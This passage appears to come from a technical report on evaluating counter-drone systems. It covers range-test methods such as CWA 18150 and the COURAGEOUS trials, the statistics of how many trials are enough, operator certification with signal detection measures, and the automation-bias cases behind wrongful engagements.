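On 9 November, five federal departments announced a broader agreement on testing and using counter-drone systems. The FAA will assess the risks of proposed systems, recommend ways to reduce those risks, and restrict airspace if it considers that necessary (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). The agencies plan a list of approved technologies, but an FAA official said anyone who wants the agreement's text must file a freedom of information request (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*).

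The separate assessments will matter because the military already plans to try other weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, a reprinted Pentagon announcement, lists four systems chosen for a pilot programme, including lasers from other companies and the Leonidas microwave weapon. The White Sands results cannot show that these other weapons are safe for aircraft, because another laser may have a different beam and interlock, and a microwave weapon could affect an aircraft's electronics without marking its fuselage.

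## Testing the complete system on a range

The depot's recognition model, identification checks and interlock may each pass their own tests but still fail when used together. For example, a correct label may reach the officer too late to be useful. To find such problems, testers set up the complete system on a range, fly drones toward it and compare its behavior with what really happened.

*Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), usually called CWA 18150, gives a detailed public method for part of this work. The COURAGEOUS project developed the method with police forces, ministries, research institutes and a few manufacturers. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published it as a workshop agreement, a type of pre-standard that can be produced quickly, and states that it is not an official standard.

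The European test method, CWA 18150, covers detection, tracking and identification but not firing. A system could therefore get top marks and still fire at the wrong aircraft, drop wreckage on a road or have a broken interlock. In *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*, the project's team calls this limit "highly artificial" and wants later work to include stopping the drone. Until then, an evaluator can use CWA 18150 for the early steps but has to add tests for the rest.

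### Choosing the scenarios

Developers want repeatable tests under controlled conditions, while users want to know how a system performs in bad weather and busy surroundings. A scenario is a compromise between the two. CWA 18150 has ten:

- **Sensitive sites:** prison, airport, nuclear plant and government building.
- **Public events:** stadium, outdoor concert, political rally and international summit.
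- **Borders:** land and maritime.

All ten scenarios are civilian, but users can add their own from the same template, so the depot could write one for a military fuel store. The project rated the prison the highest risk. It rated the summit the lowest because the organizers can strictly control the area and use several counter-drone tools.

A test script specifies the flights for the scenario. CEN's sample script for a land border lists the drone's model, serial number, altitude (100 metres), speed (20 metres per second) and flight mode, along with a file of waypoints. The testers also mark a monitored area on the map. The system must raise an alarm for every drone inside that area. It may display drones outside the area but should not raise an alarm for them.

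This rule suits a warning system but is not enough for one that may fire. Under it, the system should raise an alarm even when the depot's guards fly their own drone inside the monitored area. CWA 18150 also uses "identification" to mean describing the object in detail, such as naming the model, not establishing whose it is.

### Recording what really happened

Testers need an independent record of where each drone was, called ground truth. The planned route is not accurate enough, because wind and the drone's own controls push the drone off course. CEN recommends putting the same model of GPS logger on every drone. In the COURAGEOUS trials, the testers also kept the autopilot's record in case the data were inconsistent.

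The test can't be more accurate than the loggers that record position, so testers can't use a logger that is off by five metres to show that a tracker is accurate to two. The clocks must also agree, so CEN specifies a common time standard for the drones, the system under test and the weather station. Testers log the weather, radio signals and background noise because they can't control them. CEN found that manufacturers' data sheets generally omit the weather conditions during testing.

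GPS loggers record only the drones. If the system reports a track where no drone was flying, the log will not show whether the system detected another object, such as a gull, or nothing at all. Testers therefore also need an observer or a wide-angle camera to separate nuisance alarms from false alarms.

CEN prefers to connect every system to a shared store that records its output during the test, which makes it harder for a supplier to alter the results afterwards. For a system that can fire, the testers should also record when each approval, refusal and firing command occurs, and when an interlock blocks firing.

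### Blind runs, harmless traffic and quiet periods

A crew that knows a drone is due at 10:15 will be watching for it. In the COURAGEOUS trials, a "red team" played the attackers. Many flights followed programmed routes, but police units also flew blind missions without a set path to make the movements more erratic. Testers at the depot could choose start times at random, leave some slots empty and launch from behind buildings. The range safety officer should sit apart from the crew, because he or she has to know the schedule and be able to stop any run.

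The red team should simulate nuisance flyers as well as attackers. The project reviewed more than 200 drone incidents in Europe and attributed 55% to people who often break the rules but do not necessarily mean harm, and 10% to terrorists. A realistic script for a civilian site would therefore include more nuisance flyers than attackers.

CEN suggests testing with harmless or confusing objects and signals, such as an authorized drone that leaves its flight plan while still broadcasting its identity, a falconer's bird, reflections of a drone in water or glass, and noise from a lawn mower or jackhammer. A trained falcon does not fly like a flock of gulls, so the depot should also record the birds that pass naturally. A light aircraft can fly past at an agreed distance while the counter-drone system's weapon is disabled.

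Some periods should contain no drones at all. CEN includes such runs to find false alarms, but its formula for the false alarm rate can mislead:

false alarm rate = false alarms / all alarms

Here "false" covers every wrong alarm, whatever its cause. Suppose a system raises four wrong alarms a day. If the testers' flights cause 76 correct alarms that day, the false alarm rate is 5%. If the flights cause only four, the rate is 50%, and on a day without drones it is 100%. Because the rate changes even when the system does not, the evaluator should also report wrong alarms per day, as Sandia does.

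A short test without false alarms is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. If false alarms occur at random and none appears in T days, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/T per day. Forty hours without a false alarm are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 1.8 a day. Lowering that limit to one a day requires three full days and nights without a false alarm, and the test should include dawn and dusk if birds are active then.

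### How the European method scores a system

*An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues, 2024) gives the scoring formulas. Software first matches the system's detections and tracks to the GPS logs. It then calculates the measures below, converts them to scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and combines the scores using weights the user chooses.

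| Function | What the testers measure |
|---|---|
| Detection | Position error, nearest and farthest detection, share of detections that were real, delay before the first detection |
| Tracking | Share of the flight covered, number of separate tracks, duplicate tracks, tracks with no drone, position and speed errors, longest unbroken track, delay before the first track |
| Identification | Share of alarms that were right (precision), share of required alarms that the system gave (recall), wrong alarms, missed alarms |

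A single measure can hide a weakness. Suppose a system follows a drone for 45 seconds, loses it for 10 and then follows it for another 45 under a new track number. It has covered 90% of the flight, but its longest unbroken track covers only 45%, and the break should have cancelled any approval to fire. An evaluator of a firing system should give the number of breaks more weight than the total coverage.

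The score for detection range depends on the route:

far range score = (farthest detection − nearest point of route) / (farthest point of route − nearest point of route)

If a drone flies in from 2 km to 500 metres and the system detects it at 1.4 km, the score is 0.6. If the testers start the same flight at 1.4 km and the system detects it at once, the score is a perfect 1. Scores from different routes therefore can't be compared, and the report should also give the detection distance in metres.

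Precision and recall are often combined in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The COURAGEOUS team measures right and wrong identifications by how long they last. That is reasonable for surveillance, but even a brief error can be enough to cause a shot. If the software wrongly labels a bird as a drone for three seconds, the error takes up less than 0.1% of an hour-long test. The evaluator should count each such error separately, however short.

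Weights can also hide a bad result. Suppose product A scores 0.95 for detection, 0.90 for tracking and 0.50 for identification, while product B scores 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75. With equal weights, both average 0.78. If identification counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, B scores 0.78 and A scores 0.71. For a system that may fire, a minimum score for each function is safer than any average, because good detection cannot make up for poor identification.

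### The trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain

COURAGEOUS tried out the method in three countries:

| Place | Dates | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 6–10 March 2023 | Outdoor political rally |
| Belgium | 2–6 October 2023 | Maritime border |
| Spain | 22–26 April 2024 | Land border |

During the Belgian trial, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told Janes (2023) that several companies' claims to detect 90% or 95% of drones were "worthless" without a standard test.

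The trials did not give buyers performance figures for individual systems. The project's report on the Spanish trial leaves out all such data because many companies made that a condition of taking part. Borghgraef, Vandewal and De Cubber (2024) explain in *COURAGEOUS* that the Belgian organizers used the results to judge the test method, not to rank the systems.

Mohamoud and colleagues first ran the scoring software on three versions of a simple simulated system whose abilities they already knew. They then used it to process data from more than 20 real systems in two trials, which shows that the calculations work on real data. The project team also says the trials confirmed that the method can distinguish better systems from worse ones, but outsiders cannot check this without the scores. A buyer should ask each supplier for its own results and the accompanying scripts and weather records.

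### The American guidelines and Project Flytrap

Tests by different agencies produce data that nobody can combine. To address this, the American guidelines of March 2026 require every evaluation of technology against small drones to record the same core performance data, according to ExecutiveGov's *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* quotes a warning in an official summary about data in "disparate silos of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality". The task force, JIATF 401, also hopes to avoid duplicate tests and show companies which capabilities to work on.

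The Department of War says the published text gives companies and partners a clear framework for testing and producing data. An evaluator who adopts it should check that the core data cover harmless aircraft, refusals to fire and cases where an interlock blocked firing. The test plan can add any that are missing.

The first exercise to use the guidelines was Project Flytrap 5.0, which the US Army's V Corps led in Lithuania in May 2026. *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (Scher, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian forces assessed more than 20 systems there. An Army team took instrument measurements, and soldiers who used the equipment gave their opinions. The exercise also tested how the systems worked with a shared command network, where a label or track could easily get lost between two products that work well alone.

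Combining instrument data with soldiers' opinions is a strength, because a log might show that an alert appeared on time, while the soldier could explain that another window was covering it. All the military services and the agencies that have joined the task force can use the data. Scher's account, an official Army article, gives no scores, so it is evidence that the guidelines are in use but not that any of the systems performed well.

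### From simulation to live fire

Testers should start with the stages in which a mistake can do the least harm.

| Stage | What is real | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The system's software | Whether the rules and timing work, including in rare situations |
| Replay | The software and recorded sensor data | How the checks treat real traffic |
| Dry run | Sensors, drones, crew and displays, with the weapon disabled | Whether the whole chain reaches the right decision in time |
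| Live fire | Everything, with uncrewed targets | What the weapon does to the drone, and where wreckage and missed rounds land |

Testers learn the most about wrongful engagements from the dry run, in which the crew goes through every step and the system records when it would have fired. As at White Sands, testers can put an aircraft behind the target and check that the interlock blocks the command to fire. They should begin live fire only after the dry runs have produced no command to fire at a harmless aircraft or in a forbidden direction. They should add any fault they find to the simulation so that later versions of the system are tested for it.

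Live fire can still reveal problems that the earlier stages miss. On 26 May 2026 several European companies demonstrated their products at Sēlija in Latvia, a new NATO range for uncrewed systems. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, reports these results:

- An interceptor from the Latvian company Eraser failed on its first attempt, and the target returned unharmed. It succeeded in a later demonstration.
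- The Kreuger 100, from Nordic Air Defense, hit its target, missed on the second attempt and hit on the third.
- The Blaze, from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, found, approached and hit its target. It flies itself, but an operator decides whether to set off the warhead.

These results confirm that the interceptors can bring down a drone in light rain, but there were far too few attempts to establish how often. Two hits in three attempts are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, and one hit in one attempt with a rate as low as 5%. An operator who expects a target drone also has an easier decision than one who might be looking at a police drone.

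The size of the range also limits what can be tested. Sēlija's cleared ground is 2 km by 2 km. A drone flying at 130 metres per second, the speed in Sandia's example, would cross it in about 15 seconds. If flights stay over that ground, no test there can show whether a system would detect such a drone at the 4.5 km the depot needs.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system has a true failure rate p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely, and treat higher rates as ruled out with 95% confidence:

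upper limit on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. The table also shows how many trials testers need if one of them fails.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Before they start, testers should decide how many trials to run and what counts as a failure. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop when the results look good, or to discount a miss by calling it a practice run.

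The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, so 59 flights by one drone along one route do not support a claim that the site's failure rate is below 5%. Varying the drones, routes, crews and weather makes the claim more believable.

If a crew fires at 59 hostile drones and hits them all, it probably misses fewer than 5%, but the trial doesn't measure wrongful engagements. To measure those, testers need to include harmless aircraft, as in the identification trials.

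Live fire is a poor way to test whether a system wrongly engages harmless aircraft. Testers cannot put a crewed aircraft in front of an armed weapon to see whether it fires, and even with expendable drones they would need too many trials. The depot in the earlier example could tolerate one wrongful engagement per 520,000 harmless tracks. To support that limit, testers would need about 1.56 million trials without a wrongful engagement, which would take more than a century at 40 trials a day.

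Testing each check separately seems to reduce the number of trials needed. With the earlier split of one in 100 for recognition and one in 5,200 for the later checks together, about 300 trials without a failure would support the first limit and about 15,600 would support the second. Since each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, confidence in both is at least 90%.

However, the later checks must be tested on tracks that the recognition model has already misclassified. If the model misclassifies one harmless track in 100, collecting 15,600 such tracks naturally takes 1.56 million harmless tracks, the same number as before. The separate tests save effort only if the testers can find or create misclassified tracks faster than they occur at the depot.

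### What simulation and recorded data can add

Recordings are the closest substitute for live traffic. The depot sees about 1,000 harmless tracks a week, so it would need 30 years to record 1.56 million, but 30 similar sites could record that many in one year. This is a good practical reason for the shared data that the American guidelines are meant to produce. The sites have to be similar because even a million tracks from a desert would be of little use for testing how a system handles gulls on a coast.

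Replay works better with a radar that covers the whole sky than with a camera that turns toward one object at a time. If new software would have pointed the camera at the gull instead of the quadcopter, the recording has no picture of the gull. Crews also cannot query a recorded aircraft or call its pilot, so replay may not show whether those checks would have prevented a shot.

Simulation can respond to what the crew does, and it can produce thousands of rare cases, such as a light aircraft crossing behind a drone just as a sensor fails. But the results are useful only if the simulator behaves like the real system. Testers can check this by withholding the results of some range flights from the simulator's builders, asking them to predict those results, and comparing the predictions with the logs. If the simulator predicts detection at 1.5 km but the radar detects the drone at 1.1 km, the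 simulated crew has more time to act than a real crew would. The comparison should include failed runs, because a simulator that reproduces only successes can't be used to estimate failures.

Even an accurate simulator leaves out some of the world. Suppose it is right about every kind of harmless object it contains, but a share d of real harmless tracks are of kinds it lacks. In the worst case, the system fires on all of those:

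real failure rate ≤ (1 − d) × simulated failure rate + d

A million simulated runs without a failure put the simulated failure rate below about three in a million. But if a share d = 1% of real tracks is missing from the simulator, the upper limit on the real failure rate is still about 1%, and another million runs would hardly change it. The only way to lower d is to look at real traffic. If testers examine 299 independent recorded tracks and the simulator contains every kind they find, d is probably below 1%.

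Simulation cannot replace real data, but it can make much better use of the data available. The depot could sensibly use pooled recordings to show what flies there and how often the recognition model misidentifies it, simulation to create more examples of the difficult cases, and dry runs to check both. A few live shots can then be reserved for testing the weapon itself. Even together, these methods may not support a figure of one in 520,000. If they don't, the managers should see the limit that the evidence does support, and can lower the risk by restricting when the weapon may fire.

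### How trials can mislead

Programmed flights make results comparable, but a supplier can tune its system to straight lines and regular zigzags. Results are harder to compare when suppliers choose the flights. The Government of Canada's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2024 Test Plan Template* asks companies to set their own test objectives and request the types and numbers of red-team targets they want. This suits product development, but a buyer cannot compare two companies that asked for different targets. One option is to let the supplier plan some of the flights and keep the rest secret from it.

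Test surroundings can be unrealistically simple. An open range has few buildings to hide a drone or reflect its signal, and a daylight trial provides little evidence of how a system performs at night. The Government of Canada planned its 2025 urban trial for daylight because testing in the city at night would probably be too difficult. For 2027, its *CUAS 2027 (Urban) Test Plan Instructions* offer sensor positions at ground level, on balconies at two heights and on a high-rise roof. A score achieved on the roof should not be used to justify placing a sensor at street level.

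A system can also perform better in tests when the supplier's crew operates it. An engineer who helped write the software may recognize a false track by its flicker, which a guard with a week's training might miss. At Sēlija, the companies were demonstrating their own equipment. The depot should run the same scripts with its own guards and report the two sets of results separately. The supplier's staff should adjust the system between runs only if the testers record the change.

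CEN notes that the ethical challenge evaluators report most often is pressure from interested parties to misrepresent findings. Misrepresentation is harder when the test plan fixes the scoring in advance and the report lists every discarded run with the reason.

It is dangerous to score an armed system only by how many drones it hits, because hitting friendly drones raises its score. In a hypothetical trial with 20 hostile drones and 20 friendly ones, system A destroys 19 hostile drones and three friendly ones, while system B destroys 17 hostile drones and no friendly ones. System A scores 22 and system B scores 17, but three of A's points come from destroying friendly drones.

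The results should show, for each kind of aircraft, how often the system fired, held fire or ran out of time. A hit after the drone has passed the stopping distance counts as a failure, even if the drone falls. On that basis, system B looks safer, but the test included only 20 friendly drones, so its true rate of wrongful engagement could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

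## Testing and certifying operators

A range trial shows how a system performs with the trial crew, but many other people will operate it over the years. The person who approves a shot is a verification layer and, like a recognition model, makes errors at some rate. The depot's evaluator should estimate each operator's error rate before that operator uses an armed console.

### What an operator has to show

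An operator needs to show the ability to do five things:

- Recognize drones, birds and crewed aircraft on the displays the site actually uses.
- Question the software's label when other evidence contradicts it.
- Apply the weapons control order and the rules of engagement.
- Withhold fire when the target is doubtful or the shot is unsafe, even if others are pressing for it.
- Hand over a watch, including any faults, unresolved tracks and friendly aircraft still flying. Aboard Gettysburg, the new watch did not know that IFF was failing.

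### What current courses require

The US military trains its counter-drone operators at a joint school at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. According to the Department of War's *Drones 101*, the school offers three courses, for operators, planners and the leaders of military posts, which last one to three weeks. Students learn about 24 types of commercial drone, including some that American forces fly. Operators practise in trailers that mimic a base's command centre, and each class ends with a joint exercise against a simulated threat. *Drones 101* does not give a pass mark for the courses.

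The U.S. Army has a skill code for warrant officers in installation counter-drone protection, effective October 2027. To earn it, they must successfully complete an operator course at Fort Sill, but the code's entry lists no required score.

The U.S. *Air Force Job Qualification Standard* (2023) is much more detailed. Trainees receive a GO or NO GO for each task, where GO means that they can do it without help, using the proper instructions. A third party must certify every task. Trainees at fixed sites must show that they can positively identify a drone, jam it, troubleshoot faults and cope with degraded communications.

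Trainees only have to explain the three weapons control orders and the order to hold fire. The general tasks and fixed-site drills do not require them to refuse a shot, challenge a wrong label or hand over to the next shift, although units may add their own tasks. A GO (a passing grade) is also weak evidence of accuracy if it rests on one demonstration, because an operator who correctly identifies only 80% of drones has an 80% chance of passing.

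Police officers train at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Huntsville, Alabama. The FBI's *Announcement of the NCUTC and Initial Training* (2025) describes a three-week course that leads to certification as an operator. The first class had 12 officers. The announcement gives no pass mark or expiry date for the certification. In June 2026, JIATF 401 announced that it was placing military instructors at the centre, where the curriculum includes detecting drones at night (Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Partners with FBI to Expand C-UAS Training for Law Enforcement*).

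When the FBI announced the course, certification did not give state and local officers the power to act against drones. Congress extended that power to some state and local departments in December 2025, on condition that officers were properly trained, the Associated Press reported. Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law* explains that the new law, SAFER SKIES, requires both training and certification. Because the law now requires the certificate, the public has a stronger interest in knowing what officers must do to earn it.

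NATO countries also train together. *JIATF-401 Drone Defense Marketplace broadens allied access to counter-drone capabilities* (Scher, 2026) describes a 20-day course in Poland that prepared 20 Polish, Romanian and American students to teach others. Most of the students had no experience with military drones. The course ended with the live-fire destruction of a jet-powered drone, which is good evidence that the students could use the weapon but doesn't show whether they would hold fire on a friendly drone.

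### Scoring hits and false approvals

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well an operator can tell hostile targets from harmless ones and how willing the operator is to fire. A hit is an approved shot at a hostile target, and a false approval is an approved shot at a harmless one.

The theory assumes that each track gives the operator an impression of how hostile it is. Hostile tracks give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The operator approves a shot when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, use a version in which both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

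hit rate = Q((t − m) / s)

false approval rate = Q(t / s)

Here t is the threshold, m is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and s is their width (the standard deviation). Q(x) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is greater than x. A tester can work backward from the two measured rates to get the operator's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), and criterion, c:

d′ = m / s = z(hit rate) − z(false approval rate)

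c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false approval rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling the two groups apart. A negative c means the operator leans toward firing, and a positive c toward holding fire.

The table compares two invented operators. The last two rows apply their rates to the earlier example, in which 98 hostile drones and ten harmless objects remained flagged after the radar and camera checks.

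| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 98% |
| False approval rate | 10% | 31% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.56 | 2.55 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.78 |
| Hostile drones approved, out of 98 | 88 | 96 |
| Harmless objects approved, out of 10 | 1 | 3 |

Operators A and B are equally good at telling hostile drones from harmless objects, but B is much more willing to fire. A pass mark based only on hits would favour B, and one based only on d′ would not separate them, even though B approves three times as many wrongful shots.

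A site should therefore set both a minimum hit rate and a maximum false approval rate. If an operator fails, d′ and c help show why. An operator with a low d′ needs more recognition practice or a better display. One with a good d′ but the wrong c needs to relearn when the site's rules allow a shot.

The best criterion depends on the site. With C_W as the cost of a wrongful engagement and C_M as the cost of a missed attack, it is:

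best c = (1 / d′) × ln[(C_W × share of tracks that are harmless) / (C_M × share that are hostile)]

The next table applies this to an operator with a d′ of 2.55, assuming that half the tracks are hostile.

| Situation | Cost of a miss : cost of a wrongful engagement | Best hit rate | Best false approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| War zone, only small uncrewed drones in the area | 20 : 1 | 99% | 46% |
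| Equal costs | 1 : 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Airport, gun or missile | 1 : 100 | 30% | 0.1% |

At the airport, this operator should refuse most shots at real attackers, because approving more of them would put too many harmless aircraft at risk. To approve 90% of justified shots with only 0.1% false approvals, an operator would need a d′ of about 4.4. Being more willing to fire would not raise the operator's d′, so the airport needs better evidence on the display or a less dangerous effector.

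The best threshold for calling a track hostile also depends on what share of tracks are hostile. An operator who has practised on a mix in which half the tracks were hostile may therefore set the threshold too low at a site where 999 tracks in 1,000 are harmless.

If an operator makes no errors of one kind, the z-score for that error rate is infinite and d′ can't be calculated. A common fix is to add half an error to the count and one track to the total, so zero false approvals in 60 tracks becomes a rate of 0.5/61, or 0.8%. The test report should also give the raw counts, since d′ looks more precise than a small test can justify.

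### The Patriot losses of 2003

In 2003, Patriot units shot down two coalition jets, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Both Patriot crews accepted the system's mistaken identification of the jet as a missile.

John Hawley, the Army psychologist, traced the losses partly to training. Crews had rehearsed routine drills and would have passed a test made up of them, but they had little practice in judging when the system was wrong.

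Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output, even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, examines causes in the user, the technical design and the organization. Patriot's classification rules were a design problem, and its operators' training was an organizational one. If many operators fail on the same planted error, the evaluator should suspect the display or the training course before blaming the operators.

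### Experiments with wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

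In the easier trials, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. This is encouraging for military training, but it does not prove that the training made the difference. The civilians took the test three years before the cadets. They also scored only 52% in practice, about what guessing would achieve, so they had good reason to take advice.

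Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44–45% of these trials. That figure is hard to interpret because only about half the trials included correct advice, which would mean that people rejected roughly 90% of it. The count probably includes trials in which the person's first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. A certification test can avoid this problem by recording the operator's own judgement before the label appears, then scoring the tracks where that judgement and the label differ.

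Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting a system's correct advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down.

Wrong advice had a much larger effect on radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

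These percentages do not apply to radar tracks, but the study design is useful because operators also see many correct labels before a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better recognition model may therefore make operators worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

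Operators may follow a wrong label without noticing that other evidence contradicts it. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) recorded brain activity during a virtual-reality drone task in which the AI gave deceptive advice. Signals at the front of the head were weaker when operators followed the AI than when they resisted it. The paper interprets the weaker signals as a failure to monitor for conflict, not a miscalculation. If so, telling operators to be careful may help less than showing the contradictory evidence next to the label.

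### Time pressure, workload and nuisance alarms

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that software helped people most when they had the least time, but that they also tended to follow its wrong answers. Even with its help, they were less accurate than the software alone. Adding a person who only repeats the software's task could therefore make the result less accurate. The depot's operator may do better, because he or she can get evidence that the recognition model lacks, for example by phoning the guards.

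Kaza and colleagues used a simulated radar display to measure the effect of workload. Participants clicked on each object to see details such as its speed and identification response, then followed a decision tree to label it hostile or non-hostile. Following the tree correctly gave a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, for a sensitivity (d′) of 2.8. Each object took about 12 seconds, so participants could finish about ten in a two-minute round, and the software labeled the rest at random.

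A simple model built on those figures roughly matched the results. For 15 objects, it gives a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 20%, which lowers d′ to 1.5. The true effect on untrained people may be worse, because Kaza and colleagues used data from only 18 of the 28 participants and discarded those who completed fewer than 55% of the tasks. A certification test must include the results of people who fall behind. The certificate should also state how many tracks the operator has shown they can handle at once.

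Having too little to do can harm an operator's performance as much as having too much. Russell and colleagues warn that staff who grow complacent after many nuisance alarms may also record the causes of alarms wrongly, which hides faults that maintenance could fix. A short test with an attack every few minutes cannot reveal this loss of attention.

Fatigue can make an operator's confidence misleading. In an experiment on detecting undersea threats, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms (*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*). Their detection performance did not decline when they had automatic cues, so a test that measured only detection would not have revealed the change in confidence. Operators who will work nights should take part of the test at night.

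### A sound test session

No single session can be realistic and also contain enough attacks to measure a hit rate, so the depot could use two.

The first is a recognition test for each operator, with 60 hostile tracks and 300 harmless ones. An operator who makes no errors probably has a miss rate below 5% and a false approval rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. At 12 seconds a track, the test takes 72 minutes plus breaks. The harmless tracks should include many that the depot's own software has misclassified, because operators will have to catch those errors.

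The second is a full watch for the whole crew, using the software version and displays that they will use on duty, with simulated tracks and the weapon disabled. Most of it should be dull. The crew might see the usual nuisance alarms and friendly flights for hours, with one or two attacks at random times or none. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* notes that operators also coordinate with air traffic control, site security and emergency responders, so the session should include their calls. The testers then add some of these events:

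| Planted event | Right response | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The software confidently labels a gull as a drone | Check the camera and refuse the shot | Whether the crew refuses, and on what evidence |
| The software labels an attacking drone as a bird, late in the watch | Override the label | Distance of the drone when the crew acts |
| The camera image freezes | Report the fault and stop relying on the image | Time until someone notices |
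| A friendly drone returns late and sends no reply | Keep it "unknown" and call its unit | Any approval to fire |
| A hostile reconnaissance drone appears under weapons hold | Withhold fire and ask higher authority | Any approval to fire, and time until the request |
| An officer playing a part calls a friendly track hostile | Someone objects | Who objects, and whether the shot stops |
| The watch changes while a fault and an unknown track are outstanding | Pass on both | What the new crew can report before looking at the display |

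The share of planted errors should depend on the length of the test. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studied alerts about cyberattacks on drones, the AI was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. Both the right and the wrong answers included some with high confidence and some with low, so participants could not simply trust the confident ones. This mix suits a short test of whether people examine the evidence. Over a whole watch, a crew that saw 30% errors would soon learn to distrust every label, so the rate should stay close to the system's real one.

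Testers can measure how much a label sways crews by showing them the same recording of a gull, labeled "bird" for half the crews and "drone" for the other half. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second approve a shot, the "drone" label caused most of the false approvals.

Crews should know that testers plant errors, but not when they will do so. Afterwards, testers should show them each error and the evidence that could have revealed it. An operator who approves a shot at a crewed aircraft should fail automatically. A refusal that turns out to be wrong should count in the score but not be punished, or operators will learn that approving is safer for them.

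Too few attacks occur in one watch to measure a crew's hit rate, so the depot should pool results from many watches. The operator's certificate should name the role and the system. A crew with a new member should complete at least a short exercise together before going on duty.

### How long a certificate should last

Under the U.S. Air Force standard, operators need to recertify on a task only after a break of more than 366 days, although they still undergo annual or other required evaluations. Unless another requirement applied, an operator could spend nearly a year away from the console and still be certified on return.

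That seems too long for a skill that depends on practice and on knowing current drones. Officials at the Fort Sill school say enemy tactics change almost daily. In FedScoop's *FBI counter-drone training isn’t keeping pace with demand*, a White House official compares counter-drone teams to bomb squads and says that "to be good, you need to do it a lot."

Police departments may struggle to provide that practice. Some told the head of a drone-safety group that they needed 16 hours of counter-drone cover but could provide only six, because their trained officers had other duties. Tampa had just one certified officer before the World Cup. Even a well-qualified officer working alone has no trained colleague to take over the watch or give a second opinion.

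A reasonable starting rule for the depot would be a certificate that lasts one year but lapses after 90 days without a watch or simulator session. These periods are a judgement, and the depot should adjust them as short simulator checks between full tests show how quickly its operators' skills fade. If the checks include five harmless tracks a week, each with a planted wrong label, an operator will see 260 a year. If the operator approves none of them, their true rate of false approvals on such tracks is probably below 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If errors start to rise three months after the full test, the certificate should last three months.

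## Approving a system for live use and testing it again after changes

To decide whether the system may fire at real targets, a commander needs to know how many wrongful engagements to expect in a year, what the law allows at the site and how long the test results will remain valid. Separate test results for the software, the crew and the interlock are not enough for that decision.

### Combining the error rates

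Take an invented site, quieter than the depot, that records 10,000 harmless tracks a year. The recognition software wrongly labels 1% of them as drones. The identification checks wrongly call 5% of those hostile, and the operator approves a shot at 2% of what remains:

10,000 × 1% × 5% × 2% = 0.1 wrongful engagements a year

If those rates hold, the site should expect one wrongful engagement every ten years. If the operator instead approves half of what the machine presents, the site should expect 2.5 a year.

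The same operator could easily produce both figures. In a test on ordinary harmless tracks, most of them obviously gulls, the operator might approve only 2%. But at this site only five harmless tracks a year reach the operator, all of them already misjudged by both the recognition software and the identification checks. The evidence that caused the software's error may also mislead the operator, so testers have to measure the operator's approval rate on tracks that both earlier checks got wrong.

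The identification rate needs the same care, because the tracks that pass recognition are the most drone-like. The table shows what happens if identification wrongly passes 40% of those tracks instead of 5%.

| Identification wrongly passes | Operator approves | Wrongful engagements a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.1 |
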